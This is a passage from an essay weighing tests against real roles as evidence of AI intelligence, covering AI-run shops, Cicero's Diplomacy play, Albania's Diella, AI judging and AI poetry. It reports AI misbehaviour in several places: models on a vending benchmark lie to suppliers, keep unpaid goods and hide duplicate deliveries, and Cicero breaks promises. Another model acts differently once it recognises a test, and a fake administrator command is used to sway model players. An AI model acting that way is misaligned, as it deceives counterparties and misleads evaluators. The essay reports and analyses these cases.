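Most errors in a shop don't ruin it if someone notices them in time. Suppose the first agent still gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong, but catches and repairs nine errors out of ten before they do any harm. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, so its chance of finishing rises from 13 to 82 per cent. If it catches only half of its errors, the chance is 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent.

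A year of Vending-Bench 2 takes at least 3,000 messages. If each message were a step, an agent that made one lasting error per thousand steps would get through the year about 5 per cent of the time. At one per ten thousand, it would get through about 74 per cent of the time. The best models now regularly finish the year in profit, so they must either recover from most of their errors or make mainly harmless ones.

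The arithmetic also assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, but in the early models it did. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business had failed, it treated the $2 fee as theft, and each message made it less likely to check the stockroom.

This is a serious problem for the decomposition reply. Tests of separate tasks measure how often an agent errs, but testing whether it can repair its mistakes requires a test long enough for it to run into them. The household-robot benchmark prevented this by correcting the robot's history before each episode. A longer test, such as Vending-Bench, can leave the agent's earlier mistakes in place.

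### Twelve hours, sixteen hours, a month

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Sonnet 3.7, the first Claudius, at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

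METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the result for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested that spring, was only "at least 16 hours". For a shop manager who works eight hours a day, 16 hours is two days' work.

Sonnet 3.7 kept a shop open for a month, though badly, because a shop can absorb many mistakes. Extrapolating from METR's figures would have ruled this out, if we assume that the risk of failure is the same in every hour and nothing can be repaired. On those assumptions, even a model with a 12-hour horizon would have a 0.5^(160/12) chance, or about one in ten thousand, of getting through a working month of 160 hours. METR's tasks each have a fixed goal and a definite end, so they are a better measure of how much a model can do in one piece of work than of whether it can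 keep a business going.

### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), an article on the Polish site Spider's Web, gives details from the *New York Times*. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000, a debit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It found contractors to fit out the shop and hired two assistants at $22 to $24 an hour. It repeatedly ordered candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet but then put them on sale. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days.

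KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the shop was down about $13,000 in the spring and that Luna calculated it had to earn about $500 a day to break even. That figure looks too low if it refers to sales, because rent is about $250 a day and one assistant costs about $184 for eight hours, which leaves about $66 for goods and everything else.

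In August Luna dismissed an assistant who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Most employers would have dismissed the assistant sooner. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a reporter's account of a shop with no customers and nothing useful on the shelves.

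The other business is a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, with human baristas making the coffee. Mona arranged the electricity, got permits for food and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. By May, according to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, mainly because of one-off costs. Those costs don't explain why it was still unprofitable in the autumn. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the takings.

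These results are poor, but there was no similar shop with a human manager and the same budget to compare them with. New boutiques and cafés often fail under human managers too. Andon Labs may also gain publicity from a shop that loses money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the start-up, and admits that writing about it helps that marketing. The shops do show that the same agents were fairly good at handling permits, contractors and job advertisements, but bad at working out what people nearby wanted to buy.

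### The shop as an examination

Andon Market turns a role into a test, as the extension reply proposes, and uses a bank balance as the score. It also tests the ability to find problems without being given them, which the role argument claimed tests leave out. Luna had to notice for itself that the neighbourhood had enough candles, as the minister had to notice the housing problem, and it seems to have missed this.

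We couldn't have learned this from the score alone. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes another simulated vending business, notes that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeds or fails. High rent could equally have caused a loss of $13,000. We know about the candles because people went into the shop and looked at the shelves, which is closer to how voters judge a minister than to how examiners mark a test.

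A human manager would also have been given a goal, so the fact that Luna's owners set its goal is only a weak objection. But the owners also made one large decision themselves, to open a boutique on an expensive street. A sensible person with $100,000 might have refused. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes leaving that sort of decision to Claude Fable 5.2. He asked for a business that would earn him $20,000 in a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and waterworks cities are planning. Mollick still set the aim, but Fable had to find a business worth running. If the service makes money, that will be better evidence of human-level intelligence than anything Luna has done.

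The rescues are a harder problem. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 per cent of its steps and repairs half of them, and the people around it catch four-fifths of the rest. Lasting damage then comes from

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

of its steps, and it gets through 200 steps 82 per cent of the time. On its own it would manage 37 per cent. The accounts would show only the first result, and a reader would take it for the agent's own reliability. Human shopkeepers have help too, but a good one knows when to telephone her accountant. Claudius didn't ask whether the onion contract was legal. Testers could deal with this by recording each rescue and whether the agent had asked for it.

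But they can't just stop rescuing it once real people depend on the shop. Andon Labs legally employs Luna's assistants, and its staff make sure they get paid when Luna cancels a shift. In Stockholm, an economist asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Nobody can hold Luna to an employment contract, so strictly speaking Andon Labs has the role, even though Luna does much of the work. Legal responsibility matters for the assistants, but a law making Luna liable wouldn't make it better at choosing stock.

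Profit is also an imperfect measure of a good shopkeeper. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about what its previous supplier had charged, quoting the prices it had really paid multiplied by about 0.79. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of them without lying, so a model can score well honestly, but its score doesn't show whether it did.

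The score misses aspects of both character and judgement. A shopkeeper who cheats her suppliers may find in two years that nobody will give her credit, and a clever one would foresee this. The simulation ends after twelve months, so ruining a reputation in the last week doesn't reduce profit. In a longer test, this judgement would add more to profit, but honesty that isn't profitable still wouldn't raise the score.

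Claude Fable 5.2 showed another way that a test of a role differs from the role itself. It ranked only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, despite a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relaying Andon Labs, reports that it identified the task as a test and even recalled how the benchmark's paper sets up demand for each product. When a supplier went out of business, it treated this as a possible trap. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and bargained weakly. Its suspicion was partly correct, because the designers do plant dishonest suppliers. Its low rank may therefore reflect how it behaves in tests more than how it would run a shop, and only a trial in a real shop could distinguish the two.

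Andon Market's lease runs for three years, long enough for a decent record. But Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told KTVU that the company will replace Luna's model as better ones come out. Project Vend likewise went through three models in 2025. If Andon Market is thriving in 2029, its owners will have good reason to trust AI managers, but the shop will have been run by a series of models, each using notes from earlier ones. To find out whether a single model can pursue a goal for three years, Andon Labs would have to keep the same one in charge for the whole lease, even after better ones came out.

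## Statecraft in a game and in office

Luna did much of the work at Andon Market, but Andon Labs held the legal responsibility. In politics, an AI's skill and its position can match even less closely. Meta's Cicero beat most people at a game of negotiation and conquest without holding any office. Albania's Diella received the title of minister in September 2025, when it was known for helping people get official documents.

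### Cicero's forty games

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players each command one power, such as France or Turkey, and compete for provinces called supply centres. Whoever controls a majority wins. Before every turn, the players talk privately in pairs and can make promises, but no rule makes them keep them. They then all submit their orders at once. Units can support the moves of another player's units, so players need allies and have to trust people who have good reason to betray them.

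In 2022 Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, which joined a language model to a planner. The language model had learned from almost 13 million messages in 40,408 online games. By itself it could only have imitated those players, so the planner told it what to aim for. Cicero repeated these steps every time it sent or received a message:

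1. The planner predicted what every other player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose a good move for Cicero, and a move for the other player that would help Cicero and that this player might plausibly make.
3. The language model wrote a message to fit those two moves, such as a request for support into Bulgaria.
4. Filters rejected messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

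Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. Seven equally good players would average about 14.3 per cent each. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Nobody had told its opponents that they were playing a machine, and only one mentioned suspecting it, in a chat after a game.

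Cicero seems to have won mainly by choosing good moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, some with messages and some without. The best form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero also won 20 of the 24 games they ran with people. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats in those games, so they would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance.

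When people in these games suggested a move to another person, they changed that person's plan 21 per cent of the time, while Cicero's suggestions to people did so only 11 per cent of the time. The players knew a machine was taking part and may have discounted advice that seemed to come from it. Still, a politician who was brilliant at strategy but poor at persuasion would not get much done.

### Whether Cicero lied

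Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the records of its games and, in *AI Deception*, called it an expert liar. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero's computers failed for ten minutes, and it later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

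Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare players' promised moves with their actual moves. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people. People did so in 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of those to each other. These figures are rough, since about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false positives. They are also compatible with Park's examples, because a player who rarely lies can still do so when it matters most.

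The planner's arithmetic helps to explain how both descriptions can be fair. When Cicero chose its final move, it looked for the highest value of

expected value + 0.003 × ln(probability that a person would make this move after the same conversations).

Suppose Cicero has promised to stay out of the English Channel, and people who have said such things stay out 90 per cent of the time and attack 1 per cent of the time. The second term then favours keeping the promise by

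0.003 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.0135.

If expected values run from 0 to 1, Cicero kept its word when an attack would improve its prospects by one percentage point and broke it when the gain was two. A promise therefore affected its choice only when the options were nearly equal. Cicero's messages were supposed to match its plan at the time, so many of its promises were probably sincere when it made them. That doesn't excuse the North Sea promise, which Cicero made after planning to attack. Its mention of a girlfriend probably came from the language model's imitation of people.

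Successful deceit is evidence of ability, though it reflects badly on character, because a lie works only if the liar has some idea of what the other person believes. Cicero's record is mixed even at deceit. People suspected that 14.4 per cent of its messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of each other's, although by the software's count it broke its word less often than they did.

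### General models at the same board

Bakhtin's team built Cicero for this one game, but Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) found in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that ordinary language models could play the full game, conversations included, without special training. Each model they ranked played France in 20 games against six copies of one small model. Larger models generally did better, with OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 at the top. Between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid, even though the instructions listed every legal move. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

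The small models often wasted turns by not moving their units. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that holding still never wins, and one small model's victories as France rose from three in ten games to nine in ten. As with the persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass the Turing test, people had worked out what the model was doing wrong and told it what to do instead.

They also studied persuasion by setting up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then giving Turkey one round of talks to change that. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command ordering the other players to obey Turkey worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, and moved them more than twice as far. The players being persuaded were all copies of one small model. Ministers can't rely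 on such commands to win over a hostile parliament, so skill at persuading these players may not carry over to people.

Negotiating doesn't always help the better player, either. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on average without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 held back from taking its neighbours' land because it was on good terms with them. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also runs one of its tests without negotiation, to check whether a model can play at all.

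### What the board settles in advance

The game tests several abilities that a politician needs, such as guessing what rivals want and planning with people who may be lying. But its rules fix in advance much of what the minister with the hospital waiting lists had to find out or argue about.

| | In Diplomacy | In the minister's work |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Seven, all known from the first turn | Colleagues, doctors, judges, journalists and patients, with new ones appearing all the time |
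| Map | The same provinces in every game | Housing was missing from her picture of the problem for two years |
| End | A win, an agreed draw or a turn limit | Elections interrupt the work but don't finish it |
| Victory | A majority of supply centres | Half the country thinks she ruined it |

Cicero also had little need to plan far ahead. It considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how it would affect a relationship later in the game. The league also hid players' names, so a player Cicero had betrayed in one game could not recognise it in the next. A minister who breaks her word to a colleague may have to deal with him for another six years, so she needs to foresee the consequences.

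Supporters of tests can fix some of these problems. A league that showed players' names and ran for several years would reward a good reputation and still be a game. The map is harder to fix, because a designer who adds hidden provinces has still decided what there is to discover. Victory is the hardest, because if players could dispute what counts as winning, with no umpire to settle it, they would be engaged in real politics.

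### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put Diella in charge of public procurement, which means choosing the companies that build roads or supply hospitals for the state. Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional costume. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the website for government services, and addressed parliament as the new minister.

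Rama said that Diella would award all public contracts and make them "100 per cent" free of corruption, according to a Greek report in Reporter, *Διόρισε ρομπότ - υπουργό για τη διαχείριση δημοσίων συμβάσεων*. The government gave no details at the time about how people would supervise Diella. According to MIR Online, officials didn't plan to leave procurement entirely to it. Its constitutionality was disputed from the start, with Rama defending it and the opposition Democratic Party calling the minister unconstitutional and ridiculous.

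The government seems to have moved more slowly than the announcement implied. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated Media and Information Agency notice apparently from after the appointment, reports that the human minister for the economy, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message in November 2026. Rama announced that a second system, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* calls Gjoni a virtual assistant, as Diella was before becoming a minister.

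Rama also changed the promise. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him saying that, contrary to what people had first heard, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. He hoped Albanians would come to believe that the right companies had won. More than a year after the appointment, he was still describing this as a future change.

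Other reports concern the people around Diella. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. These are allegations, and even if they are true, they have no bearing on how well the software can compare two bids. They do suggest a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible minister. Although nobody can bribe a program, a dishonest official can write a contract's requirements so that only his cousin's firm meets them, and the program would award the firm the contract by applying those requirements correctly.

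An ordinary test could partly show whether Diella could do the job. Examiners could give Diella a hundred old tenders that courts had found to be rigged, mixed with a hundred honest ones, and count how many of the rigged ones it caught. Noticing the cousin would be harder, because his name might not appear in the papers.

### The office and the infant king

The philosopher John Searle explained in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) what an appointment like Diella's does. A screwdriver turns screws because of its shape, but a banknote buys bread only because people accept it as money. Searle's general rule is "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as money in a particular country. He imagined a tribe whose wall crumbles to a line of stones. The stones can't keep anybody out, but they still mark the border as long as people treat them as one.

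Offices work the same way. When people accept someone as a minister, her signature can commit the state to a contract, and she acquires duties too. None of this changes her abilities, and Diella's promotion didn't by itself improve the software. Searle allowed, however, that everybody can be wrong about a particular case, since a perfect forgery isn't money even if every shop takes it. If the Albanian constitution reserves ministries for human beings, Diella isn't a minister, however many people call it one. Lawyers would settle that question by reading the constitution, and they would learn nothing about Diella's intelligence.

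Human history has a plainer example in Henry VI of England, who twice held a role he was unable to fill. He became king in 1422, when he was less than nine months old, and a council governed in his name. In 1453 he fell into a stupor that lasted more than a year, during which he recognised nobody, but he remained king. His situation was the reverse of that of the castaway on her island, who had ability but no role.

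A defender of the role argument can reply that it concerns pursuing significant goals, not holding titles, and that the infant Henry pursued no such goals. That is a fair defence, but it means that a role is evidence only of what its holder does in it. We would have to find out who did the work before crediting anyone with it. In England in 1422 the council did it, and in Albania it may be officials and programmers.

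It seems natural to infer that a judge or a surgeon is clever, usually because of how she got the job. She passed examinations, and people who had watched her work for years chose her over others. Henry, by contrast, got his office by birth, and Diella got its office from a prime minister who wanted to show that he was fighting corruption. The judge's or surgeon's office is good evidence of her ability, but some of that evidence comes from the tests she passed. This helps the supporters of tests a little, since it suggests that people already rely on tests when they treat a role as a sign of intelligence.

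### What judges leave out of their opinions

Judging lies somewhere between playing a game and governing. Other people prepare the record and the question for the judge, much as they would prepare a task, but her decision binds the parties because of her office.

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law at the University of Chicago, thinks that language models can't learn to judge as experienced judges do. His argument, from the discussion of Chen's essay at Leiter Reports, runs roughly as follows:

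1. Language models learn how courts decide from words, chiefly the opinions that judges write.
2. Judges put only the legally relevant facts and rules into their opinions.
3. In some cases, especially on appeal, other considerations decide the matter, such as economic policy, political preference or a sense of what is fair.
4. So models never see the reasons that decide those cases.

Premise 3 is the central claim of legal realism, a school of thought about a century old. Leiter adds that models decide cases more like law students than like judges, and an experiment supports this.

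Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges and to law students. In the four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o, like the students, responded to precedent and hardly at all to sympathy. Legal scholars call this formalism, which means deciding cases by the rules alone.

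If each judge saw one version, only about eight judges decided each, so a few unusual judges could have made a large difference. The experiment also used only one case, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the pattern also appeared in another experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The question was which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules without a mistake.

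### Whether the students' way is worse

Posner and Saran conclude from this that the machine is the worse judge, though one could easily conclude the opposite. They think judges' willingness to depart from a rule that would have bad results is a strength. They also point out that GPT-4o decided as students do, and argue that it must therefore be worse than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, quotes this passage and says it cracked her up.

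The joke is a weak argument, because professionals may be better than students at managing trials and telling when a witness is lying, but worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. Experienced drivers are similarly better than learners but more likely to steer with one hand. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the result shows the fallibility of human judges, their superior wisdom, or perhaps both. Posner and Saran say the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions in the philosophy of law. As with the disputed outcomes of the minister's work, an examiner can record how a system decides a case but can't mark the decision right or wrong without taking a side.

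Asking a model to predict how judges would rule tests its understanding of them without taking a side on how they should rule. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their paper that Claude wrote and they lightly edited, Posner and Saran report asking GPT-4o to predict the ruling of a panel of judges. It still followed precedent and dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant. This is more damaging than the original result, because a person can disapprove of judges who give way to sympathy and still know that they do it. GPT-4o apparently lacked that knowledge or didn't use it.

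### Ignorance or lack of intelligence

A commenter at Leiter Reports replied that a model's failure to judge like a judge seems to be "a consequence of ignorance, not unintelligence". That is surely true of some of the failure. Suppose a brilliant French lawyer starts work at an American appeals court. In her first month, she uses the published opinions to predict outcomes and is often wrong. Nobody would think her stupid. By the end of the year, she has heard the judges talk over lunch and knows which of them can't bear to see a small farmer lose his land. She has gained something like the fluency that Collins gained among the physicists.

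Leiter answered that the models are still less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. But by that reasoning, the French lawyer was less intelligent in September than the following June. It is more natural to say that she was equally intelligent throughout and that her intelligence shows in how quickly she learned.

However, ignorance isn't a complete excuse for GPT-4o. Legal realists have been writing about judges' unwritten reasons for a hundred years, and the earlier researchers had published their experiment with the 31 judges. Leiter's own comment is now on the internet for any model to read. A model therefore has access to the general fact that sympathy matters, even if it can't know what moved a particular judge on a particular day. Failing to apply a general fact to a new case is closer to a lack of intelligence than to a lack of information. (It could also be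 a habit from training, if people had rewarded the model for sounding like a textbook. Another commenter thought that developers could train a model to decide as the realists say judges do.)

To separate these explanations, someone could give a model the briefs, news reports and results from a few hundred cases in one court, then ask it to predict the results of the next fifty. If it did as well as a clerk with a year's experience, its trouble was missing information, but if it did no better than before, the trouble lay elsewhere. This would be an ordinary test, which the model could take without serving as a judge.

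Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they pass such a test. He argues that a system might predict exactly how a good judge would decide, but that its prediction would come from correlations between things like syntax patterns in legal texts. As an argument about intelligence, this has the same problem as Vannacci's, because describing the mechanism doesn't show that the system fails to reason. It is more convincing as an argument about what a court owes the people before it. A man who is going to prison may reasonably want a person to have considered his case, and a correct prediction of what she would have decided is a poor substitute.

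### Being answerable for a decision

Posner wants people to keep deciding cases, even when the two sides are almost evenly balanced. In his lecture, he said that a person should "flip the coin so we can argue about it". He wants somebody whom other people can question and criticise. His reason can't be that a person would do it better, because flipping a coin takes no intelligence.

Being answerable in this sense has two parts. The first is the ability to explain a decision, recognise a good objection and change course because of it. This ability is part of intelligence, and examiners can test it by asking questions. Posner doubts that AI systems have it, because the reasons they give may not be what produced their decisions. He may be right, but if Leiter is right about judges, their published reasons often aren't what produced their decisions either, so this gap can't be what separates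 judges from machines.

The second part is that other people can do something about it, such as overruling a judge, voting out a government or sending a corrupt official to prison. This part is a matter of moral and legal standing. A diplomat is mostly immune from prosecution in the country where she is posted, but she is as intelligent there as she is at home. Letting Albanians sue Diella would also achieve little unless it had something to lose.

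Defenders of the role argument may object that the two parts depend on each other. The minister understood her waiting lists better because a hostile parliament kept attacking her plans, and people who expect to defend a decision usually look harder for its faults. This is true and important, but it explains only how people come to use their ability well. A system could get the same criticism from auditors without facing any punishment. Haugeland's scientist raised the question of whether it would take that criticism seriously for years with nothing at stake, and only long observation will answer it.

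A role includes duties that others can enforce, so Rama holds the role and Diella only has a title. Parliament can question him about a bad contract and remove his government, while dismissing Diella would punish nobody. The arrangement is much like the one at Andon Market, except that companies that lose a tender object more persistently than shoppers who think the shop stocks too many candles.

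Those companies may be the most useful examiners. Rama expects the losers to want to "check every single page of the process". If they can, and if Diella really makes the awards, then after a few years rivals with a strong motive will have searched hundreds of its decisions for mistakes. Auditors could also compare those decisions with the awards that human officials made before. Such a record would provide evidence of what Diella can do, which the title of minister has not.

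## Single poems and a poet's work

Nobody can check a poem against rules, as a company that loses a tender can check the award. Even so, a sonnet was among the first things that a critic demanded of a thinking machine. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, lectured to the Royal College of Surgeons on mechanical minds. *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) quotes his view that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not by shuffling symbols at random. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. Jefferson published the lecture that year as *The mind of mechanical man*, and Turing replied to it in the paper that introduced the imitation game.

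Turing (1950) pointed out that if only a machine's own feelings could settle whether it thinks, nobody could be sure that other people think either. He expected Jefferson to accept an oral examination instead. He imagined one in which the witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to Christmas. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

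The line is Shakespeare's. A machine that had only stored his sonnets could print one of the best poems in English, and this would be no evidence that it could think. Turing's examiner tests the writer's grasp of the poem as well as the poem itself. The answers would be evidence of thought, because they show that the witness hears the metre, knows what people associate with winter, and can tell when an examiner is being silly.

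Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* observes that language models now write sonnets on demand, but denies that they are truly intelligent. The models can usually defend their choice of words about as well as Turing's witness. But a good critic could give the same answers about somebody else's sonnet without having written a decent line, so the examination doesn't show that the witness is a poet. Turing didn't think an intelligent witness had to be one. In another exchange in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a witness asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge declines, saying he never could write poetry.

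Jefferson's demand for feelings is harder to connect with intelligence. A woman who writes verses for condolence cards may feel nothing for the strangers who will buy them, and a heartbroken widower may write badly. Feelings give many poets a reason to write and something to write about, but they don't supply the skill. (Whether a writer with nothing at stake would keep taking trouble over her work is Haugeland's question again.)

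### Readers who preferred ChatGPT

Most experiments since have dropped the oral examination and shown people poems alone. The best known, by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, came out in 2024 and used ChatGPT-3.5, so its results are dated. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, and the first five short poems ChatGPT produced in each poet's style, regardless of quality. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a poet and five imitations. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reports that they correctly judged whether a poem was by the poet or ChatGPT 46.6 per cent of the time.

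If the 16,340 answers had been independent guesses, the share of correct ones would nearly always have fallen between 49.2 and 50.8 per cent. Each person gave several answers, which widens that range somewhat, but readers still seem to have noticed a difference between the poems and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The difference was large enough for a simple rule in Davis (2024), *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, to sort about 88 per cent of the poems correctly. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. Its main mistake is to attribute Shakespeare's own sonnets to ChatGPT.

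Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and originality. Those who were told that a machine had written the poems gave lower ratings, regardless of who had written them. Those who were told nothing about authorship rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average than the human poets' work. Porter and Machery think this was partly because the imitations were easier to understand. Participants complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense, and the poem they most often took for a machine's was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". Two-thirds said they were not at all familiar with their assigned poet.

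Davis accepts the explanation and thinks a preference for a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable, though he has no doubt that the real Whitman is better. Blind judgments of single poems were an unreliable guide to poets even when all the poets were human. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929. Students who were given thirteen poems without the poets' names praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes but were cold about a sonnet by John Donne.

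Poetry from newer models still misleads readers in the same way. Marklová and colleagues cut off Czech poems partway through, had GPT-4.5 write another stanza, and showed 126 people either that stanza or the poet's own. With contemporary poems, people identified the author correctly only 40.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 continued one unrhymed poem, about two old acquaintances meeting at a jellyfish museum, in rhyme and with stock romantic phrases. This did not fit the poem, but on average people liked GPT-4.5's stanzas more than the poets'.

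### Before and after reading the author's books

These results could be due to readers not knowing much about poetry. The best evidence on that comes from prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models from 2024 got the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

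For 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on each author's complete books, leaving out the passages the writers had been asked to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a person's passage and a machine's without knowing which was which, and no writer judged her own work.

The results before fine-tuning appear as odds ratios. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability p, the ratio equals (p ÷ (1 − p))². For the trained writers' judgements of quality it was 0.13, so

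p ÷ (1 − p) = √0.13 ≈ 0.36, and p ≈ 0.36 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 0.27.

The other figures before fine-tuning come from the same conversion:

| Who judged | What they judged | Chose the machine before fine-tuning | Chose the machine after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Likeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |
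| General readers | Likeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

(Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, give 82.7 per cent for the experts' preference for human writing before fine-tuning and 62 per cent for their preference for the machine afterwards, possibly because they count verdicts differently.)

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers mostly rejected the machine-written work, partly because of its clichés, while general readers slightly preferred it. The trained writers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did, which suggests that they were applying a learned standard. They then preferred the fine-tuned model's work by that standard, so the result can't be explained by a lack of reading experience.

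But the test left out much of what an author does. The 28 writers and the machines were all given an outline of what would happen and had to imitate someone else's style. Han Kang had to develop her style over several books, without 20 samples to work from, while the fine-tuned model started from the result. Some of the writers might have beaten the model in their own style.

Only one of the 28 was studying poetry. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) describes a small comparison in which five students of Korean literature ranked the poems in each of 40 sets of three by how naturally they read as human work. First place earned two points and second place one. Human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge, and poems that GPT-5.2 wrote without special help averaged 26.2. When researchers guided the model on measurable features of form,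 its average rose to 45.0, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

### What one poem can't show

Some faults and merits of a poet's work don't show up in any single poem. For example, all five of ChatGPT's imitations of Eliot contained the word "city" or "cityscape". A reader would find nothing odd in that after seeing one of them, but after seeing all five would suspect that the writer had only one idea about Eliot.

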